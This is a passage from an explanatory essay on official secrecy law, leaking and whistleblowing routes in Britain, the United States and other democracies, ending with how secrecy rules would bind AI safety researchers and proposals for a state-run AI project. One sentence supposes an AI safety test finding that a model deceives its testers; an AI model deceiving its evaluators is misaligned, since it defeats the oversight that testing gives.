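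That is a strong argument for leaking the Verizon order, but it does not justify copying hundreds of thousands of military and intelligence files unrelated to Americans' phone calls.

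## Secrecy law and the press in the United Kingdom and other democracies, 1911 to 2026

British officials could press the *Guardian* to destroy its copies of Snowden's files because British newspapers have no legal protection as strong as the US Pentagon Papers ruling. British judges can order a newspaper not to publish a secret, and a source who leaks one can't argue in defence that the public needed to know. Laws in some other democracies offer leakers more protection, though they have not always helped leakers in court.

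### From the 1911 act to Ponting's acquittal

Parliament passed the Official Secrets Act 1911 during a scare about German spies, and the House of Commons passed it in one afternoon. Officials had wanted a stronger law for years, because the previous act, from 1889, had produced few successful prosecutions. Section 1 of the new act covered spying. Section 2 made it a crime for civil servants, soldiers and other Crown servants to pass on any official information, however trivial, without permission.

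The government also wanted editors to cooperate, so in 1912 officials and newspaper representatives set up a committee to tell editors privately which military subjects to avoid. Its successor still issues notices on subjects such as military operations and intelligence methods. Like the American censor Byron Price's wartime notes, they are voluntary, and editors face no penalty for ignoring them. Editors who follow a notice can still be prosecuted for what they publish.

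The government failed to convict Clive Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, under section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911. During the Falklands War in May 1982, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 people. In July 1984 Ponting posted two documents to Tam Dalyell, an opposition MP who suspected that ministers had misled Parliament about the ship's movements. The act allowed an official to disclose information if it was his duty "in the interest of the State" to do so. The judge told the jury that the interest of the State meant the policies of the government of the day, which left Ponting almost no defence, but the jury acquitted him on 11 February 1985.

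### The 1989 act and the people who tested it

In May 1989 Parliament replaced section 2 with the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, which protects "more limited classes of official information". The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019) list these as security and intelligence, defence, international relations, and crime and special investigations. Leaking trivial information, such as a canteen menu, was no longer a crime, but the Act also dropped the phrase that Ponting had relied on. Parliament had considered and rejected a defence of disclosure for the public good, as the Court of Appeal noted in *Regina v Shayler*.

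David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic security service MI5, left the country in August 1997. A newspaper published his allegations about the service the next day, and within a fortnight the government obtained injunctions against further disclosures. When he came to trial, he argued that he had acted in the public interest. In *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Official Secrets Act 1989 allowed no such defence and that this didn't violate his right to freedom of expression. The judges reasoned that he could have taken his concerns to officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury convicted him that November, and he was sentenced to six months in prison. The law firm Payne Hicks Beach points out that British law allows a public-interest defence for other offences, including some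 data protection offences.

The Lords' reasoning assumes that a former officer can get a fair hearing from the service he is accusing, or from a judge reviewing its decision, and that there is time for one. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had very little time. In early 2003 she saw an email in which the NSA asked for help spying on United Nations delegations before a possible vote on invading Iraq. She leaked it, and the *Observer* published it on 2 March, less than three weeks before the invasion.

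Prosecutors charged Gun under the 1989 act. Her lawyers planned to argue that she had acted out of necessity, to save lives in an illegal war, and they asked to see the Attorney General's legal advice about the invasion. On 25 February 2004 the prosecution dropped the case before the court had ruled on her defence, saying only that it no longer had enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. Many people suspected that the real reason was that the government did not want to disclose the advice.

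### What an official and a journalist risk today

According to the Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023), the National Security Act 2023 repealed the surviving espionage provisions of the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939. The Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers leaks, is still in force.

| Who discloses the secret | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum sentence |
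|---|---|---|
| Current or former intelligence officer, or someone officially notified that the same rule applies | It concerned security or intelligence and came from the person's work; no proof of harm | Two years |
| Another civil servant, soldier, police officer or government contractor | It came from the person's work, fell into a protected class and, in most cases, was damaging to disclose | Two years |
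| Journalist or other recipient of an official's leak | The person had reason to know that the law protected it and, except for some crime-related material, that publication would be damaging | Two years |
| Anyone acting for a foreign power or intending to benefit one | The information was protected, and the person knew or should have known that the purpose was prejudicial to Britain | Life |

A disclosure is "damaging" if it causes damage or is likely to. Disclosing a security or intelligence document also qualifies if the document belongs to a class whose disclosure would probably do harm. A defendant can argue that he had no reason to expect the damage. The act's wording requires him to prove this, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 2007 that he need only raise the point, and prosecutors must then disprove it. Most prosecutions need the consent of the Attorney General, who is a member of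 the government.

Officials can also lose their jobs, and prosecutors sometimes charge them with misconduct in public office, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. No journalist seems to have been convicted under the 1989 act for publishing, though police have investigated some. In 2011 the Metropolitan Police tried to force a *Guardian* journalist to reveal a source, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Official secrets and the powerful disinfectant* (2011). A journalist who publishes in breach of an injunction can go to prison for contempt of court.

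Section 1 of the *National Security Act 2023* allows a life sentence, but prosecutors must prove both a prejudicial purpose and a link to a foreign power. An official who gives a British newspaper evidence of a danger would ordinarily have no such link. Journalists who take money from foreign states face a greater risk of prosecution. The UK government says it amended the bill to require a clear link between the funding and the harmful conduct, and that it sees no risk to legitimate journalism.

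Another act, in force since 8 July 2026, makes it an offence to obtain benefits, including information, from certain organisations designated as threats linked to foreign powers. *National Security Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiggin, reports that editors and members of the House of Lords secured a defence for people with a reasonable excuse for receiving information.

### Reforms that the government didn't adopt

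The Law Commission, an independent body that advises on legal reform, first considered these laws in *Protection of Official Data* (2017). The Open Rights Group, a campaign group, objected in *Law Commission Consultation on Protection of Official Data 2017* (2017) that the commission was proposing to refuse any public-interest defence while suggesting much longer prison terms.

By September 2020 the Law Commission had changed its mind and recommended a public-interest defence for anyone charged under the 1989 act, including journalists (Law Commission, 2020). It also recommended an independent commissioner to investigate concerns from public servants. The law firm Bindmans explains that the commissioner would be the main route for officials, who could use the defence only in rare cases where that route was inadequate.

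The proposals would also have helped prosecutors. According to Scottish Legal News' *Recommended spy laws include full defence to unauthorised disclosure*, the commission wanted to remove the need to prove damage in cases against public servants. An official who leaked something harmless could then be easier to convict than before, unless the disclosure was useful to the public.

The government deferred reform of the 1989 act to the longer term. In a written answer to Parliament on 9 March 2026 (Cabinet Office, *National Security*), the minister Dan Jarvis said the government was not considering new legislation to protect people who breach these laws. He argued that intelligence staff already had proper channels for raising concerns.

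### The *Guardian*'s hard drives

British governments have often preferred injunctions to prosecutions. In 1986 they obtained orders to stop newspapers from reporting allegations in *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former MI5 officer. The Lords lifted the orders in October 1988, more than a year after the book went on sale in the United States.

In 2013, British officials warned the *Guardian* of legal action over Snowden's files, and the newspaper had reason to take the threat of an injunction seriously. On 20 July, its staff used drills and angle grinders to destroy the computers holding the files in the newspaper's basement, while two GCHQ technicians watched. Officials said foreign spies might get at the files in London, which was a reasonable worry. But the editor had told them that copies existed abroad, and the reporting continued from New York. A newspaper with only one copy and no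 American office might have had to give up the story.

### Windscale, 1957

On 10 October 1957 workers at Windscale, a plutonium factory in north-west England, found uranium fuel burning in a reactor. They had been heating the reactor's graphite to release energy that had built up in it during operation. They put the fire out with water over the next two days. Chimney filters caught some of the radioactivity. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them late in construction, and colleagues had called them his "folly". An early estimate put the iodine-131 released at about 20,000 curies, nearly twice the higher figure for the Green Run.

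The authorities warned the public about the most urgent danger quite quickly. Staff found iodine in local milk, and within days officials had banned sales of the milk across an area that grew to about 200 square miles. People living near Hanford had received no such warning in 1949.

The explanation of the accident took much longer to come out. William Penney, who had led Britain's work on the atomic bomb, finished an inquiry report on 26 October that found poor instruments and weaknesses in the organisation as well as mistakes by staff. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons information again, and feared that the report would help Americans who opposed sharing it. He withheld the report and published a shorter account in November that emphasised errors of judgement at the plant. The government released the full report in January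 1988. The early warning probably reduced the amount of contaminated milk local people drank, but for three decades the public couldn't properly judge how the organisation had run its reactors.

### Ronald Maddison, 1953

Porton Down, in Wiltshire, was the government's chemical weapons laboratory. On 27 April 1953 a dose of the nerve agent sarin put a volunteer there into a coma. The scientists lowered the dose and continued the experiment. On 6 May they dripped 200 milligrams of sarin onto cloth wrapped around the arm of another volunteer, Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman. He collapsed and died within the hour.

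A coroner, an independent official who investigates unexplained deaths, held a secret inquest and returned a verdict of misadventure. Maddison's father could attend but was not allowed to tell the rest of the family what he had heard. Some other servicemen later said they had gone to Porton believing they were helping to find a cure for the common cold.

Police began investigating the experiments in 1999, after a former serviceman complained. The High Court quashed the original verdict in 2002, and on 15 November 2004 a jury at a second, public inquest found that Maddison had been unlawfully killed. The Ministry of Defence challenged the finding but in 2006 accepted it on the ground of gross negligence. Nobody was prosecuted. His family waited 51 years for a public finding, although an outside official had examined the death within days. The first coroner had the independence that defenders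 of internal checks ask for, but he had no audience of other volunteers, doctors and relatives who could have questioned the evidence.

### The Afghan data breach, 2022 to 2025

In February 2022 a Ministry of Defence official sent someone outside government a spreadsheet that appeared to list about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. It also contained hidden details of more than 18,500 applications, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026). Most applicants feared the Taliban because they had worked with British forces. The ministry did not notice the leak until August 2023, when somebody posted part of the data on Facebook.

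A person who helped Afghans with their applications was among the first to raise the alarm. Caseworkers in Pakistan told her there was "no cause for concern", according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a summary of the committee's findings. Journalists also found out quickly, with a *Daily Mail* reporter contacting the ministry on 17 August and the podcaster Lewis Goodall doing so five days later (Brooker, 2025, *Afghan data breach super injunction ‘deeply disturbing’ for press freedom*).

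The ministry applied for an injunction. On 1 September the judge, Robin Knowles, went further than it had asked and granted a superinjunction, which made it unlawful to reveal even that the order existed. The order kept secret a story that two journalists already had. According to the summary in the High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025), the ministry thought publicity might lead the Taliban to obtain the list and kill people on it.

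A second judge, Martin Chamberlain, reviewed the order repeatedly. He worried about the "scrutiny vacuum" it created, but kept it in force while the government worked out how to protect people. In spring 2024 a ministry witness gave evidence in private. Lawyers for the media questioned the witness at the hearings they could attend, and security-cleared "special advocates" asked the questions at the rest. By then the government planned to relocate about 20,000 people, at a cost of several billion pounds. Chamberlain concluded that secrecy was probably helping this group, though there was a significant chance it was endangering some of them. He also concluded that it was probably harming the larger group who would stay behind. He ordered an end to the superinjunction, but the Court of Appeal reinstated it on 26 July 2024.

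Parliament had even less opportunity to object. James Heappey, a former armed forces minister, briefed the opposition's defence spokesman, John Healey, on 12 December 2023, and officials served Healey with the superinjunction at the start of the meeting. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members may examine secret intelligence, learned of the breach only when the order ended. The Independent's *Intelligence committee demands to know why ministers kept them in the dark* reports that the committee did not consider classification a reason to withhold the information. The Public Accounts Committee, which checks government spending, was also not told, according to Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak*.

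The Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters* podcast notes that MPs who knew could have raised the matter in the Commons with legal protection. Doing so would have meant weighing a judge's order and a warning that people might die. Senator Wyden had faced a similar choice over the phone records, and hinted at what he knew without disclosing it.

The secrecy ended because of a review that the government had commissioned. In June 2025, Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant, concluded that the Taliban already had plenty of other data and were unlikely to target people merely for being on the list. Chamberlain found that this removed the basis for the order, and he lifted it on 15 July. None of the journalists who knew about the breach had broken the order. The public learned of the breach three years and five months after it happened and about 23 months after the ministry discovered it.

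The Defence Committee accepted that a short period of secrecy might have been justified, but thought someone should have reassessed the risk much sooner. It did not regard Rimmer's conclusions as final, because it had received other evidence that the Taliban were still targeting people who had worked with Britain. The ministry may therefore have been right to be afraid, but that doesn't explain why it failed to tell a parliamentary committee designed to receive secrets. Unlike the judges in *Reynolds*, who had not read the accident report, the judges in this case saw secret evidence and heard witnesses. They still depended on the government's assessment of the danger, and Chamberlain asked whether courts were right to give such assessments so much weight.

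On 14 July 2026 the Commons unanimously passed a bill that would impose a duty of candour on public officials (Lawless 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). Ministers agreed to include the intelligence services, with a "secure process" for sensitive information. According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, the bill would also create an offence of misleading the public. The duty would apply to inquiries and investigations, so it would mostly help people find out what went wrong after a disaster.

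### Rules in other democracies

PoliticsHome's *Without protections, spy law reform will criminalise journalists and civil servants* argues that Australia, Canada and New Zealand have versions of a public-interest defence without disastrous results. The comparison is fair for Canada but gives Australia rather too much credit.

Canada's secrecy law offers a public interest defence to people permanently bound to secrecy, mainly intelligence staff. They must be revealing a crime by someone acting for the government, and the public interest in disclosure must outweigh the interest in secrecy. They must usually have first tried a senior official and then an independent review body, unless disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The defence therefore doesn't cover revealing a danger that breaks no law. Cameron Ortis, a police intelligence official, was the first person to stand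 trial under the law. A jury convicted him in 2023 of offering or giving secrets to targets of investigations. His case didn't test the defence, since he said he had been running an undercover operation, not warning the public.

Australian law protects journalists who reasonably believe that publishing a secret is in the public interest, but officials who supply it have no equivalent general defence. David McBride, a military lawyer, gave classified documents to the broadcaster ABC, which used them in 2017 to report possible unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. He dropped a claim under the whistleblower law in 2022 after the government objected on security grounds to evidence he needed. He pleaded guilty in 2023 after the judge ruled that he could not argue that his duty to the public had required the leak. In May 2024 he was sentenced to five years and eight months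 in prison. Prosecutors had decided not to charge the ABC's reporter.

McBride had been worried that commanders were investigating soldiers too harshly, but ABC reporters found allegations of unlawful killings in the papers he leaked. A military inspector-general had opened an inquiry in 2016, before the broadcast, and in 2020 it found credible information that soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people. The internal check was working in this case, though the leak made the allegations public three years before those findings.

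Japan's secrecy law of December 2013 covers defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism. Officials who leak designated secrets face up to ten years in prison, and people who incite them to do so face up to five. The law treats newsgathering as legitimate if it serves the public interest and doesn't involve illegal or seriously improper methods, but it has no public-interest defence for the source. In the first known leak case, in December 2022, the defence ministry dismissed a naval captain for giving secrets to a retired admiral, the captain's former superior, in a briefing. The case is weak evidence of how Japan would treat someone who warned a newspaper.

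The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Britain, weighs several factors. It developed its test in 2008 in the case of Iacob Guja, a Moldovan prosecution official who lost his job for giving a newspaper letters that suggested political interference. Judges ask:

- whether the person had another effective way to report the problem
- how much the public needed the information
- whether it was authentic
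- how much harm the disclosure did
- whether the person acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

In 2013 the court applied the test in favour of Constantin Bucur, a Romanian intelligence employee who had exposed telephone tapping. In 2023 it ruled for Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC who had been fined 1,000 euros for giving clients' tax documents to a journalist. The arrangements he exposed were legal, but the judges said that disclosing such information could still deserve protection if it contributed to a public debate about possible harm. That matters for dangerous technologies, where the worst risks may come from legal activity. But each judgment depends on its facts, and a leaker learns the result only after years of litigation. The British courts have not abandoned the Shayler ruling.

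The Tshwane Principles, which 22 organisations published in June 2013 after consulting more than 500 experts, set a stricter standard. Under them, officials who disclose wrongdoing should be protected if they tried internal channels first or had good reason not to. Officials outside that protection should still have a defence if the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. The principles also hold that states should not punish journalists merely for receiving or publishing classified information. Britain's 1989 act provides neither the protection nor the defence for officials. Canada's law comes closest to providing the protection, at least for disclosures of crimes. The principles are not binding, and governments would reasonably object that their own security officials did not write them.

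### Staff of the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier AI models for the government. According to its job listing *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, it is part of the science department and recruits under civil service rules. The 1989 act therefore binds its civil servants as Crown servants, whether or not they have signed anything. AISI says some roles need no security vetting and it can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical jobs, but the act binds unvetted foreign researchers on its staff too.

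It is also settled that these staff have no public-interest defence, and that the act covers only certain subjects rather than all the information the institute holds. A test result is not an official secret under the act merely because it is embarrassing or because an AI company supplied the model in confidence. An employee who leaked it could still lose their job, and the company might sue.

No court seems to have considered how the act applies to particular AI findings, so its application has to be inferred. Evidence that a model could attack military networks would probably count as defence information. Detailed instructions for a cyberattack might be covered as information likely to help someone commit a crime. A warning that a model deceives its testers, without such details, looks much safer to disclose, unless the finding came from an intelligence agency.

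AISI says its director leads its work with the national security community, so some staff may well see intelligence material. Ministers could notify those staff that they are subject to the same rule as MI5 officers, and prosecutors would then not have to prove that a leak did damage. It is unclear whether ministers have done so. Employees of an AI company that voluntarily lends a model for testing are probably outside the 1989 act when they talk about their own research, though a government contract could bring the work it covers under the act.

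## Lawful ways to report wrongdoing in secret programmes, 1978 to 2026

The British judges who ruled against David Shayler assumed that an intelligence officer with a serious concern could take it to somebody in authority. The United States has been writing such routes into law since the Inspector General Act of 1978. Cleared employees and contractors who follow them can report wrongdoing without committing a crime, but the agency they accuse often makes the final decision on whether they keep their jobs.

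### Who can complain, and to whom

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who report wrongdoing. If the information is classified, they must take it to an authorized recipient such as an inspector general. If their agency punishes them, they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for civil servants.

Congress left intelligence staff out of that act and gave them separate rules. The table lists the main reporting routes, based on *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a Congressional Research Service history.

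| Route | Who may use it | What counts | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor or the agency head | Intelligence employees and contractors | A reasonable belief that there is lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The agency's managers |
| An inspector general | The same people | The same concerns | The inspector general |
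| The intelligence committees, through an inspector general (1998 act) | The same people | An "urgent concern": a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal for reporting an urgent concern | The inspector general, then the committees |
| An intelligence committee or one of its members, directly | Employees protected since 2014, contractors since 2018 | The same concerns as for a supervisor | The committee |

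These rules usefully cover dangers to the public that break no law, which Canada's do not. But they exclude policy disputes, which can be hard to distinguish from such dangers. An engineer who thinks a legal programme is too risky to continue may believe she is reporting a danger, while her managers think she simply disagrees with them.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out how an employee can take an urgent concern to Congress. An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. For the inspector general who covers all the intelligence agencies, that period now starts when the employee confirms that they intend to go to Congress, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, War and National Defense*, an unofficial summary of the law. A credible complaint goes to the agency head, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.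 If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee can approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the agency's instructions for protecting secrets. Nobody can challenge these decisions in court.

In theory, a few legislators could therefore hear about a danger within weeks, much sooner than the public learned of most of the harms described earlier. But they might be unable to disclose it, like Senator Wyden, who knew about the phone records and could only hint at them. An urgent concern must also involve an intelligence activity, or a false statement or reprisal connected with one, so a dangerous experiment at a secret weapons laboratory might not qualify. Staff there could still tell an inspector general.

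The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, can stop an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect "vital national security interests", but must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

### What happens if the agency retaliates

The 1998 act didn't forbid reprisals. President Obama issued the first detailed protections for intelligence employees in October 2012, in Presidential Policy Directive 19. Congress put them into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in January 2018, four and a half years after Edward Snowden's leak.

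An employee who alleges retaliation must first ask the agency to review its own decision. The agency's inspector general decides whether there was retaliation and may recommend a remedy, such as reinstatement. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but can reject it. The employee can then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. If the panel accepts, it has 180 days to finish. The agency can reject the panel's recommendation too. It has a good defence to a complaint if it can show that it would probably have taken the same action anyway.

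POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* calls protections without independent enforcement "toothless". POGO campaigns for whistleblowers, but the description seems fair. The inspector general's annual report to the intelligence committees might embarrass an agency that ignores a finding, but it doesn't restore the employee's salary. The rules also do little to protect employees from criminal investigation, which was the main threat to Thomas Drake after he helped inspectors at the Pentagon.

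### Losing a clearance

An agency can end someone's career without formally punishing them for complaining, by revoking their security clearance. They can then no longer do a job that requires access to secrets. Other agencies and contractors can find out about the revocation and may be reluctant to risk hiring them. Someone who has spent twenty years on secret work may also have little they can show an ordinary employer.

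In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court made clearance decisions very hard to challenge. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington state that serviced nuclear missile submarines. The navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required one. The justices ruled five to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the navy had followed the right procedures, but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance. They reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive branch should judge who might betray a secret. The dissenters thought Congress had promised employees like Egan a proper hearing on the reasons for their dismissal.

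Egan wasn't a whistleblower, but lower courts have relied on the ruling to reject claims that agencies used clearances to retaliate or discriminate. The justices left Congress free to set a different rule. In 2014 Congress banned agencies from revoking clearances in retaliation and told them to let staff remain in government jobs during an appeal, where practicable. But it gave staff no right to sue, as DeVine explains. Courts can still hear some constitutional claims.

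A sensible reason not to let judges restore a security clearance is that they might force an agency to share secrets with somebody dangerous. That risk doesn't explain why a court couldn't award money to a whistleblower whose clearance an agency revoked in bad faith.

### A lifelong promise to submit manuscripts

Leaving the government doesn't free a former insider to publish a warning. Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst, was in Saigon when it fell in April 1975. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, which accused the CIA of mishandling the evacuation and abandoning Vietnamese people who had worked for it. He had signed an agreement not to publish anything about the CIA without its approval, but he didn't show the agency the manuscript.

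In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled six to three, without hearing oral argument, that Snepp had to hand over his earnings from his book, although the government hadn't argued in court that the book contained classified information. The majority held that he had breached a position of trust, and that an author can't safely decide alone what might harm intelligence work. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, objecting that the government was punishing Snepp for a book with no secrets in it and that reviewers might use their power to delay criticism.

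CIA officers make this promise for life, as do people with access to certain compartmentalized intelligence. They must submit books, articles and often speeches about their work for review before showing them to a publisher. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, and an author can appeal within the agency and then go to court. Authors who publish without permission can lose their earnings, even if American prosecutors can't reach them. In 2020 a court awarded the government more than $5 million of Snowden's earnings from his memoir and speeches.

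Prepublication review can prevent accidental disclosures, and many critical books have passed it. It is a poor way to issue an urgent warning, because it can take months and the reviewers may work for the agency the author is criticising.

### Warnings that got through

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had worried since the 1970s that a fire or plane crash might set off some older American nuclear weapons, but they had limited success persuading the armed forces to replace or modify them. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported safety problems with nuclear artillery shells and with a missile carried by bombers, and the House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists with clearances to investigate. Sidney Drell of Stanford led the panel. The other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the Nobel laureate Charles Townes.

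The Drell panel reported that December. New computer simulations had shown that some weapons were more likely to detonate in an accident than designers had believed. The panel also criticised the navy's Trident II missile, whose warheads sat around a rocket motor that could explode. By then Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had removed the suspect missiles from bombers on alert. The navy kept the Trident design, so the panel got only some of what it wanted, despite its expertise and powerful sponsor.

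Two years earlier, Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a permanent body that inspects the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants and can read classified files. By law, its five members must be experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate must confirm them. The board can't give the department orders, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its formal recommendations.

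In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer working for a contractor at Hanford, was removed from a project to build a waste treatment plant after raising technical concerns. He wrote to the board, which investigated and concluded in June 2011 that managers were discouraging staff from reporting safety problems. The energy secretary accepted the board's recommendation to correct this. Tamosaitis's employer still dismissed him in 2013, and he later settled his legal claims for $4.1 million.

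The best-known use of the 1998 act concerned President Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on 25 July 2019. An intelligence employee complained that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate his political rival Joe Biden and Biden's son. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent. Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, didn't send it to Congress within seven days because White House lawyers said much of it was covered by executive privilege, which lets a president keep some communications confidential.

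The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the director had no duty to send the complaint, because the president's alleged conduct wasn't part of an intelligence activity. But the law required Atkinson to tell the committees about his unresolved disagreement with Maguire, so they learned that a complaint existed. After a public row, the White House released a record of the call and Maguire sent the complaint to Congress on 25 September. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him.

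The route worked in that legislators got the complaint in about six weeks, despite resistance from the president's lawyers. Under the law at the time, only the president could dismiss Atkinson, after giving the intelligence committees written reasons 30 days in advance (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). In April 2020 Trump wrote to the committees that he was removing Atkinson because he had lost confidence in him, and immediately put him on leave. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide whether a concern is urgent.

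In each case, somebody competent could examine the evidence without permission from the people it embarrassed, and the findings had a powerful audience that wanted them. The Sandia engineers had the expertise years before the Drell panel, but they had no sponsor strong enough to overcome resistance from the armed forces. Atkinson was easier to dismiss than a panel working for Congress, but the opposition party controlled the House and was eager to see the complaint.

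Publicity helped in all three cases. Newspapers had written about the nuclear weapons before Congress appointed the Drell panel, the safety board publishes its recommendations, and the Ukraine complaint was front-page news before the committees could read it. The cases are therefore better evidence that independent experts can use secret information well than that a completely confidential system would be enough.

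### The dismissal of the watchdogs

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. They included the Defense Department's Robert Storch, whose office handled urgent concerns from four intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The emails cited changing priorities. A 2022 law required Trump to give Congress detailed reasons 30 days in advance, but he did not.

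Eight of them sued. The government argued that Congress couldn't limit the president's constitutional power to remove executive officials in this way. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. An inspector general can therefore win in court and still not get the job back, which must make it riskier to uphold a complaint that the president dislikes.

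Also in January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had written the most thorough public account of the phone records programme. That left one member, too few for a quorum, so the board could no longer approve major new investigations or reports. Two of the dismissed members sued. The government pointed out that the law creating the board doesn't expressly protect its members from removal. A judge ruled for the two members in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended his ruling that summer.

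These changes left the laws on reporting wrongdoing in place but made the people who apply them less independent. That independence was one reason reporting worked in the earlier cases.

### Reporters' passes, homes and records

The press has also become a riskier alternative. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon introduced rules that let officials revoke the building pass of any reporter they judged to be a security risk, including for soliciting information the department hadn't authorised for release. Officials said that entering the building was a privilege and that the rules protected secrets. Most major news organisations handed in their passes instead of agreeing to the rules. The *New York Times* sued, and in March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that central parts of the policy were unconstitutional.

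In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed Justice Department rules that had protected reporters' records and testimony in leak investigations. She said investigators would seek them only as a last resort, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). In January 2026, while investigating the contractor Aurelio Perez-Lugones, FBI agents searched the home of the *Post* reporter Hannah Natanson and took her phone, laptops, an audio recorder, a hard drive and an exercise watch. It was the first search of a reporter's home in a national security leak investigation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026).

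Bondi said the leaks posed a grave risk to national security and to people serving the country. Prosecutors had a specific reason to suspect the devices contained evidence. They alleged that Perez-Lugones had sent Natanson secrets through an encrypted messaging service, that the information had appeared in her articles days later, and that the two had set their messages to delete after a day.

The devices also contained a great deal of material unrelated to Perez-Lugones. Natanson had more than 1,200 confidential sources in over 120 federal agencies and parts of agencies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The magistrate judge, William Porter, had rejected several drafts of the warrant before approving one limited to records from or about Perez-Lugones since October 2025. Prosecutors hadn't told him about the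 Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which restricts searches for reporters' materials when the reporter isn't the suspect. Porter later wrote that he might have refused the warrant if they had told him.

In February 2026 Porter ruled that he would search the devices himself instead of having a separate team of government lawyers do it. The government objected that a judge might not recognise classified passages and could return them to Natanson. The concern was reasonable, and Porter did refuse to hand everything back at once. Judge Anthony Trenga upheld his order on 4 May. He found that perhaps only a handful of documents concerned the alleged crime, while more than a thousand were unrelated reporting materials, and that the 1980 act barred the government from searching the protected materials in this case.

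Prosecutors continued to pursue reporters' sources by other means. They subpoenaed three *New York Times* reporters about their sources for articles on the presidential aircraft donated by Qatar, but withdrew the subpoenas in July after admitting legal errors (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*). In a case about an article on a top-secret military operation abroad, they also obtained an order for LinkedIn to hand over 18 months of data showing whom a group of journalists had contacted. The journalists had published nearly 1,000 stories in that time, and fewer than 5 per cent seemed related to the leak, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*.

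On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously told the trial judge to narrow the LinkedIn order because it would have exposed many unrelated sources. The court refused to cancel the order, as Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* reports. Judge Harvie Wilkinson wrote that there is "space under law for both" the security and speech claims. The ruling mostly protects people who talked to the same journalists about something else. It protects the suspected source much less, and the same court held in 2013 that a reporter can't use the First Amendment to resist a legitimate, good-faith subpoena to testify in a leak case.

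## Proposals to put frontier AI under state control, 2024 to 2026

The secrecy rules that bind intelligence staff would apply to many more AI researchers if the government took charge of their work. Since 2024, a number of people have predicted or proposed some form of government control. Some have in mind a single secure federal project, others expect the government to gradually tighten its control over private companies, and others want the public to own those companies.

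### A single government project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long online essay called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "IV. The Project", he predicts that the US government will have some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, and then superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

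He expects AI developers and cloud providers to enter a joint venture with the government, more or less voluntarily, and to work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He doesn't think the government has to buy the companies. Shareholders might still own the models on paper, while officials decided what to do with them. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. They would need clearances to work in the sealed rooms that agencies use for classified material. The model weights and training methods would be secret, and presumably much of what the researchers learned about the models' dangers would be too.

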